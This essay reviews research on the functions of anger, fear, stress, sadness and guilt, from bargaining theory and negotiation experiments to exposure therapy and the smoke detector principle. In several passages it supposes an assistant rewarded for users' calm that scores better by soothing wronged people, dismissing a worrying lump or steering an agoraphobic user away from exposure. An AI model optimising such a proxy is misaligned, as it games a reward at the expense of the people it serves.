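Functional accounts treat emotions as responses to how a person's goals are going. *On the Function of Boredom* sets out one version, in which people feel happy when a goal succeeds, anxious when something threatens it, sad when it has failed for good, and angry when it has failed but they might still recover it. A traveller who loses her seat on an overbooked flight might be furious while the airline could still find her another, and sad once the last plane has gone. Both feelings are unpleasant, but on this account only the anger occurs while effort could still solve the problem.

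Anger has also been linked mainly to approach, in work on animals, young children and adults reviewed in *On the Importance of Both Dimensional and Discrete Models of Emotion*. Until the 1990s, most theorists had assumed that every negative emotion motivates people to withdraw. *A meta-analytic review of anger management activities that increase or decrease arousal* (Kjærvik and Bushman, 2024) describes how anger directs blood to the muscles. The racing pulse that a calm reward would penalise is therefore part of getting ready to act, although this preparation is more useful for physical action than for tasks such as filling out a form.

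The evolutionary psychologists Aaron Sell, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides proposed a more specific theory in 2009, that anger evolved for bargaining. In their theory, a person gets angry when someone places too little weight on her welfare, and the anger leads her to push the offender to treat her better, for example by threatening to harm him or to stop cooperating (UC Santa Barbara, *UCSB Study Links Strength and Beauty to Anger, Pro-War Attitudes*).

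A little algebra shows what the theory predicts. Suppose a colleague can gain a benefit *B* by doing something that costs you *C*, and he gives your interests a weight *w* compared with his own. He will do it if

*B* > *w* × *C*

so by doing it he reveals that *w* is less than *B*/*C*. If he wastes 30 minutes of your time to save himself 5, he must weigh your time at less than a sixth of his. If he wastes the same 30 minutes to save himself an hour, he might still care about your time as much as his own. You lose half an hour either way, but the theory predicts that you'll be angrier in the first case.

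*The grammar of anger* (Sell, Sznycer and colleagues, 2017) reports 23 experiments across six cultures that tested predictions like this. People reported more anger when someone had harmed them for a small benefit or had targeted them specifically. These results fit the bargaining theory better than a theory that anger depends only on the size of the loss.

People with more bargaining power should also feel entitled to better treatment and get angry more easily. Researchers at the Center for Evolutionary Psychology reasoned that, in ancestral conditions, strength gave men such power and attractiveness gave it to women. The 2009 study linked both traits to anger. Strong men may just have learned that others back down, which would explain the link in men without evolution. But if power does make people anger more easily, then a lack of anger in people with little power is poor evidence that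 they are treated fairly, as is the contentment that Sen described.

These evolutionary arguments don't show that anger is good for the angry person, because natural selection favours traits that help people leave descendants, even if those traits make them miserable. An emotion that worked well in a small band, where everyone knew who had been wronged, might also work badly in a dispute with a company's payroll department. Experiments are needed to find out whether anger helps people now.

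### Puzzles, ski slopes and elections

The psychologist Heather Lench and her colleagues reported several experiments in *Anger has benefits for attaining goals* (2024). In most of them, students looked at fifteen pictures for five seconds each, supposedly for a memory test. The pictures were neutral or chosen to produce anger, amusement, desire or sadness. To anger students at Texas A&M University, the researchers used images that insulted the university, such as people in its shirts wearing diapers and carrying baby bottles, according to The New York Times' *Don't Shut Down Your Anger. Channel It* (2023). The samples and comparisons below come from Kara-Yakoubian's *New psychology research reveals how a negative emotion can help you succeed* (2024).

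| Task | Participants | What went with anger |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult anagrams | 233 students | More solved than in the neutral group, and more time spent trying |
| Logic puzzles for prizes, with students reporting their own scores | 242 students | More cheating than in the neutral, desire and sadness groups |
| Skiing video game | 288 students | Faster times on a hard slalom than in the neutral and sadness groups; no difference on an easy jump |
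| Reaction-time game for money | 100 students | Faster reactions in a block designed to frustrate |
| Voting in the 2016 and 2020 US elections | 989 and 416 people | More voting among those who expected to be angry if the other candidate won |
| Protecting money in an imagined scenario | 125 students | More protective steps than in a neutral group or a physiologically aroused one |

The anagram study had about 47 students in each of its five groups. With groups that small, two averages usually have to differ by about 0.4 standard deviations to be statistically significant, so the gap between the angry and neutral students was probably at least that large. A gap of that size would put the average angry student ahead of roughly two thirds of the neutral group. That is a sizeable benefit from looking at insulting pictures for about a minute, but the true effect may be smaller, because small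 studies tend to exaggerate the effects they detect.

The results differ in how much they support the functional account. In the anagram and skiing studies, the students were angry about an insult to their university, which had nothing to do with the task. Their anger may have made them try harder at whatever came next, but it can't have helped them notice what was blocking their goal. In the reaction-time game, the task itself made people angry, but it did so by giving them very little time to respond, which could speed up anyone's reactions. The journal also later published a correction that revised every paragraph of that study's results. The election surveys are even weaker evidence of causation. People who care a lot about politics are more likely to expect to be angry and also more likely to vote, and taking their expected fear into account, as the researchers did, wouldn't remove that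 problem.

The scenario about money is the most interesting one for a calm objective. People whom the researchers had aroused but not angered did less to protect their money than angry people did. If anger helped only by raising arousal, both groups should have done as much. This was a small study of imagined choices, but it suggests that anger's usefulness doesn't come only from arousal.

Neuroscience News' *Unlocking Anger's Potential* reports that Lench also found amusement or desire was sometimes associated with greater success, so other emotions may be able to substitute for anger. An assistant that replaced a student's anger with amusement might leave her just as persistent with an anagram, but one that made her drowsy presumably wouldn't. The cheating fits the same pattern as the successes, since angry students tried harder to get prizes, including prizes they hadn't earned. "Reaching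 one's goals" therefore benefits the angry person but may harm others.

### Getting a better deal

The bargaining theory predicts that anger changes how other people behave, and negotiation experiments test this more directly than anagram experiments can. In 2004 the psychologists Gerben van Kleef, Carsten De Dreu and Antony Manstead had students sell mobile phones by computer to a buyer who was in fact a program. Some sellers received messages expressing anger about their offers, while others received happy messages or ones without emotion. Sellers conceded most to the angry buyer, apparently because they inferred that the buyer had a strict limit and might walk away.

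Later experiments found many conditions under which anger fails to win concessions. Van Kleef and Stéphane Côté reported in 2007 that people with little power gave way to an angry opponent whether or not the anger seemed appropriate. People with more power conceded less when they thought the anger was inappropriate, and wanted to retaliate. In experiments by Eric van Dijk and colleagues (2008), anger backfired when the other side had a chance to deceive the angry person or had little to lose if the deal failed. Hajo Adam and colleagues (2010) found that European Americans conceded more to an angry counterpart, but Asian and Asian American participants conceded less. Some people who do give way retaliate later, where the angry negotiator can't see it.

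Many of these conditions disadvantage someone with a grievance against an employer, a landlord or a bank, because the other side usually has more power and information. Anger could still be worth expressing to people who value the relationship. Paytas (2022) notes that an outburst at a loved one who has betrayed us may help them see how serious the harm was, and so begin a reconciliation.

The buyer in the phone experiments was also a program that felt nothing, so the sellers were responding to its message. A person might therefore get the same concession by writing a firm letter while physiologically calm. But she may need some real anger to be convincing face to face. Côté, Ivona Hideg and van Kleef (2013) found that negotiators who faked anger met with tougher demands because the other side trusted them less.

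### Anger about injustice

People who are too weak to bargain alone may do better by acting together. Martijn van Zomeren, Tom Postmes and Russell Spears (2008) combined 182 results on what predicts protest and similar collective action. Feelings about injustice, such as anger, predicted it more strongly than the judgement alone that something was unfair. When Nicole Tausch and colleagues (2011) studied student protesters in Germany and Muslims in India and Britain, anger was mostly associated with lawful action such as demonstrations. Contempt, which people are more likely to feel once they have given up on the other side, was associated with support for violence and other extreme methods.

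If anger drives political action, relieving it might reduce that action. Ford, Feinberg and colleagues had already raised this possibility. *The Political is Personal* (2023), by Brett Ford and other researchers, reports four studies that tested it. In two of them, Americans filled in a short survey every evening for two or three weeks. They described a political event they had been thinking about, how it made them feel, what they did about the feeling, and how motivated they were to act politically.

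On days when people in the first diary study were one point angrier than usual on a seven-point scale, their motivation to act was 0.09 points higher and their psychological wellbeing 0.04 points lower. For each point of success in distracting themselves, their wellbeing was about a tenth of a point higher and their motivation about a tenth of a point lower. Reappraisal, which means changing a feeling by reinterpreting the situation, showed the same trade-off. These daily differences are tiny. They might add up if someone distracted themselves from politics every evening for years, but the diaries are too short to show it.

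The other two studies were experiments. In one, 922 people watched either a political video clip or a neutral one. In the other, 1,277 people watched a political clip, and some of them received instructions for managing their feelings. Reappraisal and distraction both reduced anger. The researchers' model linked the drop in anger from reappraisal to a gain of 0.13 points in psychological wellbeing and a loss of 0.17 points in motivation to act. These changes can't be attributed to anger alone, because sadness and worry also fell, and a model based on sadness gave similar figures.

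Unpleasant feelings differed in how much wellbeing fell relative to the rise in motivation. In the model for the experiment with the neutral clip, outrage was associated with a rise of 1.33 points in motivation and a fall of 0.60 in psychological wellbeing. Sadness was associated with a smaller rise in motivation, 0.82, and a larger fall in wellbeing, 1.13. An assistant that counted every unpleasant feeling as equally bad would miss this difference. However, the researchers asked people what they intended to do after watching a clip, and most may have done less than they intended.

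People do get relief from looking away. In *The Emotional Cost of Political Engagement*, Walker, Son and colleagues (2026) asked 113 Americans to write about their lives up to 23 times in the eight weeks after a police officer murdered George Floyd in May 2020. Each time, participants placed their feelings on a grid of valence and arousal, and the researchers measured how far those feelings had moved since the previous entry. Engaging with politics didn't leave people in lasting bad moods, but their feelings swung more, and larger swings went with more anxiety. In the University of Toronto's *Too upset to stay engaged?*, Ford said that staying angry can be good but that "it's a heavy burden to stay mad over a long period of time". She suggested that some citizens who look apathetic have found a way to protect themselves.

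Calming one person's anger to protect her from anxiety is hard to fault, since her protest alone would rarely change a law and she alone bears the anxiety. But an assistant that did this for hundreds of millions of users might make each of them feel slightly better while preventing reforms they all wanted.

### Fitting anger

All the evidence so far concerns the effects of anger. The philosopher Amia Srinivasan thinks this leaves out a separate question, which is whether the anger fits what happened. *The Aptness of Anger* (2018) begins with a 1965 Cambridge Union debate between the writer James Baldwin and the conservative editor William F. Buckley on whether the American dream had come at the expense of Black Americans. Srinivasan uses Buckley to illustrate a common response, which is to more or less grant the injustice but object that anger about it will only make matters worse.

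Srinivasan thinks anger is apt when it responds to a real moral wrong, is motivated by that wrong, and is proportionate to it. Suppose a woman is furious because a friend lied to her. If you show her that he told the truth, she has a reason to think her anger is mistaken. If you warn her that shouting will make him lie more, she may have a reason to keep quiet, but he has still wronged her. Srinivasan compares apt anger to the appreciation of beauty. She thinks someone who knows about an injustice and feels nothing is missing something, just as someone is who knows a painting is beautiful and feels nothing in front of it.

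People whose anger is both apt and likely to backfire face a hard choice between responding fittingly to how others treat them and doing what is most likely to improve their situation. Srinivasan calls it an "affective injustice" that they have to choose at all, and Hildebrand and Jackson describe this dilemma as the heart of the problem. Srinivasan argues that giving up anger is a real loss even when it is prudent, though she doesn't claim that these people should always choose anger.

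Martha Nussbaum, the best-known contemporary critic of anger, doubts that we would lose much by giving it up. She argues in *Anger and Forgiveness* (2016) that ordinary anger includes a wish for the wrongdoer to suffer. His suffering won't undo the harm, so a victim who expects it to restore what she lost is engaging in magical thinking. It could lower his standing relative to hers, but if she wants it for that reason, she is treating the wrong as a contest over rank, when what made it bad was usually something else, such as an injury or a death. Nussbaum thinks that a victim who sees this will turn to preventing further harm.

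Nussbaum accepts one kind of anger, "Transition-Anger", which is roughly the thought that something is outrageous and must be put right, without a wish for payback. Roux (2025), in *Calm Down, You'll Make it Worse*, describes it as closer to compassionate hope, and argues that urging victims to move on to it is itself an affective injustice. The success of Nussbaum's heroes, Gandhi, Martin Luther King and Nelson Mandela, is suggestive, but they had angrier people around them, and we can't know whether they would have succeeded without that anger.

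Much of the disagreement is about whether anger has to include a wish for payback. The bargaining theory gives some reason to doubt that it does. If anger evolved to make offenders treat people better, punishment is only one means to that aim, and a sincere apology and a change of conduct should end the anger without anyone suffering. That resembles Transition-Anger more than the vengeful kind. But threats are also a means, and someone in a rage may not distinguish the means from the aim.

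Neither philosopher gives much support to an assistant that only soothes. Srinivasan's argument implies that soothing can deprive the user of something even if she ends up happier. Nussbaum would welcome the loss of anger's vengeful part, but she wants the outrage to lead to work on the problem, and a person can be calm without doing that work.

### The case for calming down

The largest body of evidence for calming angry people comes from Kjærvik and Bushman, who combined 154 studies of 10,189 participants in total. They compared activities that lower arousal, such as deep breathing, meditation and yoga, with activities that raise it, such as jogging or hitting a bag. Activities that lowered arousal reduced anger and aggression by an average of 0.63 standard deviations, which would leave the typical participant less angry than roughly 74 percent of a comparison group. Activities that raised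 arousal made almost no difference on average (0.02).

This counts strongly against the popular idea that people should let their anger out. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Does Venting Anger Feed or Extinguish the Flame?*, Bushman asked angered participants to hit a punching bag while thinking either about the person who had angered them or about getting fit. They could then blast that person with loud noise. Those who had thought about the person were the angriest and most aggressive, and a group that hit nothing was the least aggressive.

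The meta-analysis supports calming less clearly for the people an assistant would most often talk to. The table shows average reductions in anger, hostility or aggression after activities that lower arousal.

| Group of results | Reduction, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Participants whom nobody had provoked beforehand | 0.68 |
| Participants whom the researchers had provoked | 0.22 |
| People's reports about themselves | 0.68 |
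| Reports by others, such as parents or teachers | 0.10 |
| Activities that also worked on people's thinking | 0.73 |
| Activities that worked on arousal alone | 0.34 |
| Activities delivered by a digital device | 0.40 |

Kjærvik and Bushman write in their discussion that lowering arousal worked even when participants were provoked, but their own estimate for that group was not statistically significant. Its plausible range runs from a reduction of 0.45 to no effect, so calming may well help provoked people somewhat. It is more worrying that people who had just finished a course on anger reported more improvement than those who live or work with them, who noticed little change. The participants may want to say that the course worked. There were only 18 results for provoked people and 23 from other observers, compared with hundreds for the rest.

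Even so, it would be unreasonable to dismiss an effect this consistent. It held in criminal offenders, students and people with intellectual disabilities. A calmer body could greatly help a man whose temper has already lost him a job or frightened his children, and it could help the children just as much. Aggression fell as well as anger, and people who avoid a fight usually have no reason to regret it. As Paytas acknowledges, anger can also overwhelm people and impair their decisions, which is bad even for someone with a just complaint.

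Anger is also bad for the heart. Elizabeth Mostofsky and colleagues (2014) pooled studies in which patients recalled what they had been feeling before a heart attack or similar event, and found that the rate of these events was nearly five times higher in the two hours after an outburst. They estimated that among 10,000 people at low risk, one outburst a month would cause only about one extra event a year, whereas five a day would cause about 158. In an experiment by Daichi Shimbo and colleagues (2024), people spent eight minutes recalling something that had made them angry, and for up to 40 minutes afterward their blood vessels were less able to widen. Recalling sad or worrying things had no clear effect. Being furious once about stolen wages therefore carries little risk, unlike being furious every day.

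### Turning down the heat without losing the point

These findings conflict less than they appear to, because "anger" covers several things that can change separately. An angry person believes that someone has wronged her or blocked her goal and that something can still be done about it. Her body is also highly aroused, which may last for minutes or months. Most of the benefits described above could come from these beliefs and the determination that follows from them. The arousal causes some of the aggression and also harms health, especially when it keeps returning.

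If that is right, slow breathing should do an angry person little harm, because it doesn't change her belief. Reappraisal is riskier because, although it helps someone who has misread a clumsy email as an insult, it can also persuade someone who has been wronged that it wasn't so bad. Distraction doesn't change an angry person's belief, but she may stop thinking about it long enough to miss a deadline. This would explain why reappraisal and distraction reduced political motivation in Ford's studies, while accepting the feeling did not in the second diary study.

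The evidence for this reconciliation is indirect. The aroused students who took fewer steps to protect their money are consistent with it, but there were few of them. People may also need some intensity to start something tedious or frightening. Kjærvik and Bushman counted any fall in anger as success and did not ask whether participants had a real grievance or got anything done about it. Researchers could run a better test by recruiting people with an actual complaint, such as a withheld deposit, and randomly assigning them to breathing exercises, reappraisal or nothing. Six months later, they would check which participants had filed a claim, which had recovered their money, and how the participants felt about it.

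The underpaid worker's anger is based on a true belief, and she still has time to act on it. Slow breathing before she writes to her manager would probably help, since he has more power than she does and might punish a furious email. But a reward for calm doesn't measure whether a reply steadies her to pursue her claim or suggests that the company probably made an honest mistake that isn't worth getting upset about, and the second reply might well lower her pulse more.

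## What fear, stress and sadness are good for

Most of the things people worry about never happen. Someone who lies awake over a lump that proves harmless has suffered for nothing, and an assistant that talked her out of the worry would seem to have helped her. Fear therefore seems easier to do without than anger, which usually has a real cause. If the third premise of the case for calm holds for any feeling, it should hold for fear.

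### The smoke detector principle

The evolutionary psychiatrist Randolph Nesse argues that a well-designed alarm is usually wrong when it goes off. People put up with a smoke detector that goes off whenever someone burns toast because one that missed a fire could kill them. *The smoke detector principle* (Nesse, 2018) applies the same reasoning to anxiety, pain, vomiting and cough. These defences usually do little harm compared with the harm they guard against, so natural selection should have made them respond too often and too strongly.

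Suppose an animal hears a noise that might be a lion. Running away costs *C*ᵣ, whether or not there is a lion. Staying put costs nothing if there is no lion and *C*ₔ if there is one, so with probability *p* of a lion, it costs *p* × *C*ₔ on average. If running gives complete protection, the animal should run whenever

*p* > *C*ᵣ / *C*ₔ

In Nesse's example, running uses 100 calories and an attack does harm equivalent to losing 10,000, so the animal should run from any noise with more than a 1 percent chance of coming from a lion. Nesse adds that 99 percent of its responses will then be false alarms. That figure is right only for noises exactly at the threshold, since louder and more suspicious noises will come from lions more often.

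Suppose the animal hears 1,000 noises: 900 faint rustles, each with a 0.1 percent chance of coming from a lion, 80 loud rustles with a 2 percent chance, and 20 growls with a 20 percent chance. On average, lions make 6.5 of the noises.

| What the animal runs from | Runs | False alarms among them | Lions missed, on average | Total cost in calories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | none | 6.5 | 65,000 |
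| Growls | 20 | 80% | 2.5 | 27,000 |
| Growls and loud rustles (the rule) | 100 | 94% | 0.9 | 19,000 |
| Everything | 1,000 | 99% | 0 | 100,000 |

The animal that follows the rule runs from a false alarm 94 times out of 100 and still does better than one that runs only from growls. Frequent false alarms are therefore poor evidence that someone's anxiety is faulty.

It also means that people can often quieten an alarm without coming to harm. Nesse thinks this helps explain why doctors can usually relieve anxiety, cough or fever with drugs safely. Occasionally harm does follow, as when a patient whose cough is suppressed too much after surgery gets pneumonia. If the animal in the example were calmed all 100 times it was about to run, it would save 10,000 calories of running but lose 56,000 to lion attacks, even though calming it would have been the right decision 94 times.

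An assistant rewarded for calm would be in a similar position, except that it would rarely learn about its mistakes. A cancerous lump may take months to do noticeable harm. The woman's heart rate will probably have fallen by the same amount ten minutes after a soothing reply, whether or not the lump is dangerous.

Nesse points out that when signs of danger are easier to tell from harmless ones, false alarms can become rarer with no loss of safety. An assistant could help the woman tell the difference by asking how long the lump has been there and urging her to have it examined. The examination will end her worry if the lump is harmless and get her treated if it isn't.

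The rule follows from arithmetic, but there is less evidence that human fear protects people in this way. William Lee and colleagues (2006) used records of British people born in 1946 and found that 13-year-olds rated as anxious by their teachers were less likely than others to die in an accident before 25. Such deaths were rare, though, and the anxious children were more likely to die of other causes later. Justin Feinstein and colleagues (2011) described a woman known as S.M., who feels almost no fear because a disease destroyed her amygdala, a part of the brain involved in detecting threats. Strangers have held her up at knifepoint and gunpoint. The researchers thought she kept walking into situations that a frightened person would have avoided, but she also lived in a dangerous area, and a single case is weak evidence.

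### Nerves before a performance

Fear also prepares the body for effort, which could help someone about to give a speech or sit an exam. Most people would tell her to calm down, which the psychologist Alison Wood Brooks (2014) suspected was bad advice. On Russell's circle of feelings, a nervous person has to change both valence and arousal to become calm, but only valence to become excited.

Brooks had 113 people sing a rock song on a karaoke video game, most of them after making a statement about how they felt. Those who had said they were excited averaged 80 percent, compared with 69 percent for those who had said they were calm, angry or sad, and 53 percent for those who had said they were anxious. In another experiment, 140 students said either "I am excited" or "I am calm" before giving a short speech. Judges found the excited group more persuasive, competent and confident. In a third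 experiment, with 188 people, those told to get excited scored better on a maths test than those told to stay calm.

The speech result has not held up well. Poynter and Pasqualini (2025), in *Getting Excited About Public Speaking*, repeated the experiment with 74 students at a less selective university. As in Brooks's study, the students who said "I am excited" felt more excited, by about two thirds of a point on a seven-point scale, but no less anxious. Four judges saw no difference in the speeches when they rated them without knowing which sentence each student had said. Persuasiveness averaged 5.25 in the excited group and 5.28 in the calm group. The pandemic had cut the study short, so it could easily have missed a small effect. It had a good chance of detecting effects on persuasiveness and confidence as large as the ones Brooks reported, but only a 60 percent chance of detecting her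 effect on competence.

Even Brooks's original results don't show that calm people perform worse. Her participants said they were calm or tried to be calm, which is different from having a slow pulse.

The psychologist Jeremy Jamieson used another method, stress reappraisal, which teaches people that their arousal can help them. In *Turning the knots in your stomach into bows*, Jamieson, Mendes and colleagues recruited 60 students preparing for the GRE, an entrance exam for American graduate schools. Before a practice test, the researchers told half of them that people who feel anxious during a test might do better. One to three months later, the students brought in their results from the real exam.

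| | Told that arousal can help | Not told |
|---|---|---|
| Practice maths score (200 to 800) | 739 | 684 |
| Real maths score (200 to 800) | 770 | 706 |
| Change in a saliva marker of arousal before the practice test | Rose by 25 units | Fell by 11 units, which may be chance |

Scores on the verbal section did not differ. The marker is an enzyme that rises when the body prepares for action, so the group that did better at maths was also more aroused. An AI system rewarded for keeping the students calm would have scored higher by saying nothing to them. But the analysis included only the 28 of 60 students who took the real exam in time and came back. With about 14 students in each group, a few strong candidates could have produced much of the difference in maths scores.

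Larger studies suggest the benefit is real but small. *Effectiveness of stress arousal reappraisal and stress-is-enhancing mindset interventions on task performance* (Bosshard and Gomez, 2024) combined 35 randomised studies with 5,638 participants. Teaching people that stress can be useful improved their performance by 0.23 standard deviations. This estimate fell to 0.14 after a correction for studies that probably went unpublished because they found little effect. At 0.14, the average participant would perform better than about 56 percent of the comparison group. The benefit seemed somewhat larger for public performances than for written tests. Most participants were young, and none of the studies looked at people with a clinical disorder.

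Newer results are mixed. The University of Rochester reports that community college students who learned to treat stress as a tool scored higher on tests, put off less work and were more likely to stay enrolled. Thormodsæter, Ballen and colleagues (2026), in *Can we Mitigate the Impacts of Test Anxiety Through Reappraisal Interventions?*, tested reappraisal in 12 science courses at seven American colleges and universities, and it changed neither the students' anxiety nor their marks. They did confirm that anxious students got lower marks, which could mean that anxiety hurts performance or that struggling students have more reason to be anxious.

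These experiments are only weak evidence that a racing heart improves performance, but they do suggest that people can perform well with one. An assistant helping a student the night before an exam therefore has little reason to treat her pulse as the problem. An hour of practice questions may keep her heart rate high and still improve her mark more than calming down would.

### Treatments that work through fear

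Exposure therapy, the best-established treatment for excessive fear, involves making people afraid. *Using computational models of learning to advance cognitive behavioral therapy* describes how a person repeatedly faces what she fears in a safe setting, stays there and finds that the feared outcome doesn't happen. She and her therapist first rank situations by how frightening they are. Someone with social anxiety might start by meeting two or three friends and work up to giving a public talk. The treatment is effective for phobias and other anxiety disorders, obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) and post-traumatic stress disorder.

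How much fear falls during exposure therapy does not predict how anxious people are later, according to *Development of 'learn to dare!'*, which describes an online treatment for anxious children. Therapists had long monitored calm during sessions as a good sign because they thought exposure worked by habituation, the tendency of any reaction to fade with repetition.

Many researchers now favour a theory called inhibitory learning. Someone whom a dog has bitten keeps the old association between dogs and bites, but she can learn a new one, between dogs and nothing happening, which competes with it. She learns most when she is surprised. A standard formula from research on learning, due to Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner, captures this idea. If *V* is how strongly she expects to be bitten and *a* is her rate of learning, each encounter without a bite changes her expectation by

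Δ*V* = −*a* × *V*

Suppose *a* is 0.3 and she at first thinks a bite is 60 percent likely. Her expectation falls by 18 points after one harmless encounter and by almost 13 more after the next. If the dog wears a muzzle and she thinks a bite is only 10 percent likely, the first encounter lowers her expectation by just 3 points, and what she learns may apply only to dogs with muzzles. The formula is a simplification because the old association fades in it, whereas in the theory that association survives.

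On this theory, fear matters because it usually comes with the expectation of harm. A person who has calmed down beforehand, because she has taken a pill or someone has promised to protect her, expects less harm and so is less surprised when none comes. She may also credit the pill for her safety. The theory is plausible but unproven. Gromer, Hildebrandt and Stegmann (2023) wrote in *The Role of Expectancy Violation in Extinction Learning* that causal evidence for its assumptions "remains elusive". Even after exposure therapy, about 30 percent of patients with post-traumatic stress disorder still have clinical symptoms, according to *Maximizing expectancy violation and exposure outcomes in patients with PTSD*.

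A small experiment shows how relieving fear with a sedative can lead to more fear later. Wilhelm and Roth (1997), in *Acute and delayed effects of alprazolam on flight phobics during exposure*, studied 28 women who were afraid of flying. The women took two flights a week apart. Before the first flight, some took alprazolam, a fast-acting sedative, and others took a placebo. Elite Learning's *North Carolina Psychology Ebook Continuing Education* summarises the results. On the first flight, the women who had taken alprazolam felt less anxious than the others, although their hearts beat faster. On the second flight, 71 percent of the alprazolam group had a panic attack, compared with 7 percent on the first.

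Judging by how these women said they felt on the first flight, the drug seemed to help, but heart monitor readings suggested the opposite. Neither measure showed what they were learning about flying. The group was tiny, so the result needs replication. If half the women took the drug, the rise in panic was from one woman to ten.

Evidence from panic disorder is also limited. *Combination of psychotherapy and benzodiazepines versus either therapy alone for panic disorder* found only two rigorous studies of exposure combined with benzodiazepines, the family of drugs that includes alprazolam. The combination may work better than exposure alone at first, but this advantage might disappear or reverse 6 to 12 months after treatment ends. A sedative may be the right prescription for a single unavoidable flight, but *Does cognitive behavioral therapy for anxiety disorders assist the discontinuation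 of benzodiazepines* notes that long-term use of these drugs is not recommended for lasting anxiety.

Reassurance can have a similar effect to a pill. A person with OCD may ask her husband every night whether she locked the door. His answer makes the danger seem less likely and passes some of the responsibility to him, so her anxiety falls. According to *The role of reassurance seeking in obsessive compulsive disorder*, the relief is temporary, and the habit helps keep the disorder going because she never learns that nothing would have happened if she hadn't asked. *Optimising Exposure for Children and Adolescents with Anxiety, OCD and PTSD* describes a study of videotaped exposure sessions in which children who did more to feel safe, such as checking for exits or repeatedly asking for reassurance, improved less. But the most anxious children may have asked more often and also been the hardest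 to treat.

Even a therapist can become a source of reassurance. For *Making Sense of Non-Response*, researchers interviewed people for whom a short, intensive course of exposure for OCD had not worked. One said of the exercises, "I didn't (feel afraid)", because the therapist had made them feel safe. The researchers suspect that relying on this safety left some participants less able to cope alone afterwards. But comfort is not always harmful, and the difference between support and harmful reassurance is poorly understood, according to *Why Do People with OCD and Health Anxiety Seek Reassurance Excessively?* A first-time parent who asks once whether a rash is dangerous needs an answer. It is harder to tell support from harmful reassurance when an assistant can answer the same question all night.

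Sensors could still be useful in this kind of treatment. *Exposure Therapy With Personalized Real-Time Arousal Detection and Feedback* reports a pilot trial of a system that detected people's arousal during exposure to public speaking and fed it back to them to help them tolerate distress. The treatment helped with fear of public speaking, but not with social anxiety overall. The system used arousal to track how the exercise was going and did not count every rise as a failure.

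### Sadness and guilt

The use of sadness is harder to see, since it tends to make people do less. One common theory is that doing less helps when a goal is out of reach, because a person who loses interest in the goal stops wasting effort on it and can eventually turn to something else.

Carsten Wrosch and Gregory Miller (2009) followed 97 teenage girls for about a year and a half. Girls with more symptoms of depression at the start became better at giving up goals they could not reach, and those who became better at this had fewer symptoms later. The study could not rule out other causes, and most of the girls were not clinically depressed.

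Low mood also seems to take different forms after different misfortunes. Matthew Keller and Nesse (2006) asked 445 people about a recent bad period. Those who had lost someone reported more crying and a stronger wish for company, while those who had failed at something reported more tiredness, pessimism, guilt and brooding. The researchers found the same differences when they randomly assigned 113 students to imagine a major failure or the death of a loved one. Crying can bring help and pessimism can stop someone from persisting with something that is failing, so the pattern fits the idea that these states have uses. It doesn't show that the people in the study were better off for having them.

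Sadness can also lead to bad decisions. Jennifer Lerner, Ye Li and Elke Weber (2013) made some participants sad and offered them a choice between money now and more money later. To avoid waiting three months, sad participants accepted 13 to 34 percent less than those in a neutral mood. An assistant could reasonably suggest that a grieving person put off selling their house.

The evidence that guilt is useful is stronger, though much of the benefit goes to other people. June Tangney, Jeffrey Stuewig and Andres Martinez (2014) studied 476 people in an American jail and measured how readily they felt guilt (distress about something they had done) and shame (distress about the kind of person they were). Those more prone to guilt were less likely to reoffend in the year after their release. Proneness to shame did not directly predict less reoffending, and it was associated with more reoffending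 among people whose shame led them to blame others. The study was observational, so other differences between these people may explain part of the result.

Ilona de Hooge and colleagues (2011) found that guilty people compensated the person they had harmed largely at the expense of third parties, and gave up little of their own. Still, if a man tells an assistant that he feels terrible about missing his daughter's recital, the quickest way to make him feel better is to say that children forget these things. But without that reassurance, he might have apologised to her and kept the next date free.

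### When distress is disabling

None of this is much comfort to someone who hasn't left her flat for a year because of panic attacks, or who is too depressed to eat. It would be cruel to tell her that her feelings have a function. *The evolution of personality disorders* calls neuroticism, the tendency to feel negative emotions often and strongly, probably the most harmful known personality trait. It is associated with poorer relationships, setbacks at work, worse health and earlier death.

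Nesse's principle is compatible with this, because the costs in his rule are costs to reproduction. An alarm can therefore be perfectly tuned for evolution and much too sensitive for the person who has to live with it. Suppose being terrified is as bad for her as losing *S* calories. In her own interest, she should respond only when

*p* > (*C*ᵣ + *S*) / *C*ₔ

If *S* is 400, the threshold in the lion example rises from 1 percent to 5 percent. She would be better off if someone silenced the 80 alarms from loud rustles but kept the 20 from growls. *Evolutionary psychiatry* points out that many dangers are now less common or less deadly than they were for our ancestors, which may raise the threshold further. It also warns that switching off the alarm may not be safe for patients who face real threats.

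The principle also depends on the response doing little harm. A burst of panic lasts minutes, so false alarms are tolerable. *The "Clinician's illusion" and the epidemiology, diagnosis and treatment of depressive disorders* reports that Nesse and colleagues have suggested the same reasoning may apply to depression. But a depression that lasts eight months and causes someone to lose her job is far more harmful, and it's difficult to think of a danger that would justify many false alarms of that kind. Ordinary low mood after a failure may be useful, but severe depression is more likely to be a useful system going wrong.

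For people with disabling anxiety or depression, the third premise is close to the truth. They would lose little if the disorder went away, and some need immediate relief. But rewarding an assistant for keeping them calm could still serve them badly. A woman with agoraphobia probably has her calmest readings on her sofa. Exposure therapy would mean weeks of higher readings on buses and in supermarkets, so an assistant rewarded for keeping her pulse low would score better by helping her order groceries online.

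### Pursuing and judging one's own feelings

Trying to feel good can make people feel worse, even if they have no disorder. Iris Mauss and colleagues (2011) asked 69 women to read an invented newspaper article that praised the benefits of either happiness or something unrelated to it. The women then watched a happy or a sad film clip. Those who had read about happiness enjoyed the happy clip less than the others did, apparently because they were disappointed by their own feelings. The sad clip produced no such difference. In a survey of 59 women by the same researchers, those who valued happiness most were less happy and more depressed than the others, but only if their lives were fairly free of stress. People whose lives are going well may conclude that they should be happier, because they have no real problems to explain why they feel bad.

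Both studies were small and included only women. Felicia Zerwas, Brett Ford, Oliver John and Mauss (2024) studied the same question in 1,815 people, using surveys, diaries and follow-ups. They separated two attitudes that the earlier questionnaire had mixed. Thinking happiness is very important had no clear link to lower wellbeing, but people who worried about whether they were happy enough had lower wellbeing, including at later follow-ups. In the diaries, the worriers felt worse about their own feelings even during pleasant events, which statistically accounted for the link between worry and lower wellbeing. The researchers didn't assign anyone to worry, so unhappiness may also cause the worry.

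A device that scores people's feelings could encourage this sort of worry. In an experiment by Dimitri Gavriloff and colleagues (2018), 63 people with insomnia wore a sleep tracker and received invented reports about their night. Those told they had slept badly felt more tired and were in a worse mood during the day than those told they had slept well. An assistant that told a contented person her stress score was poor might similarly make her stressed.

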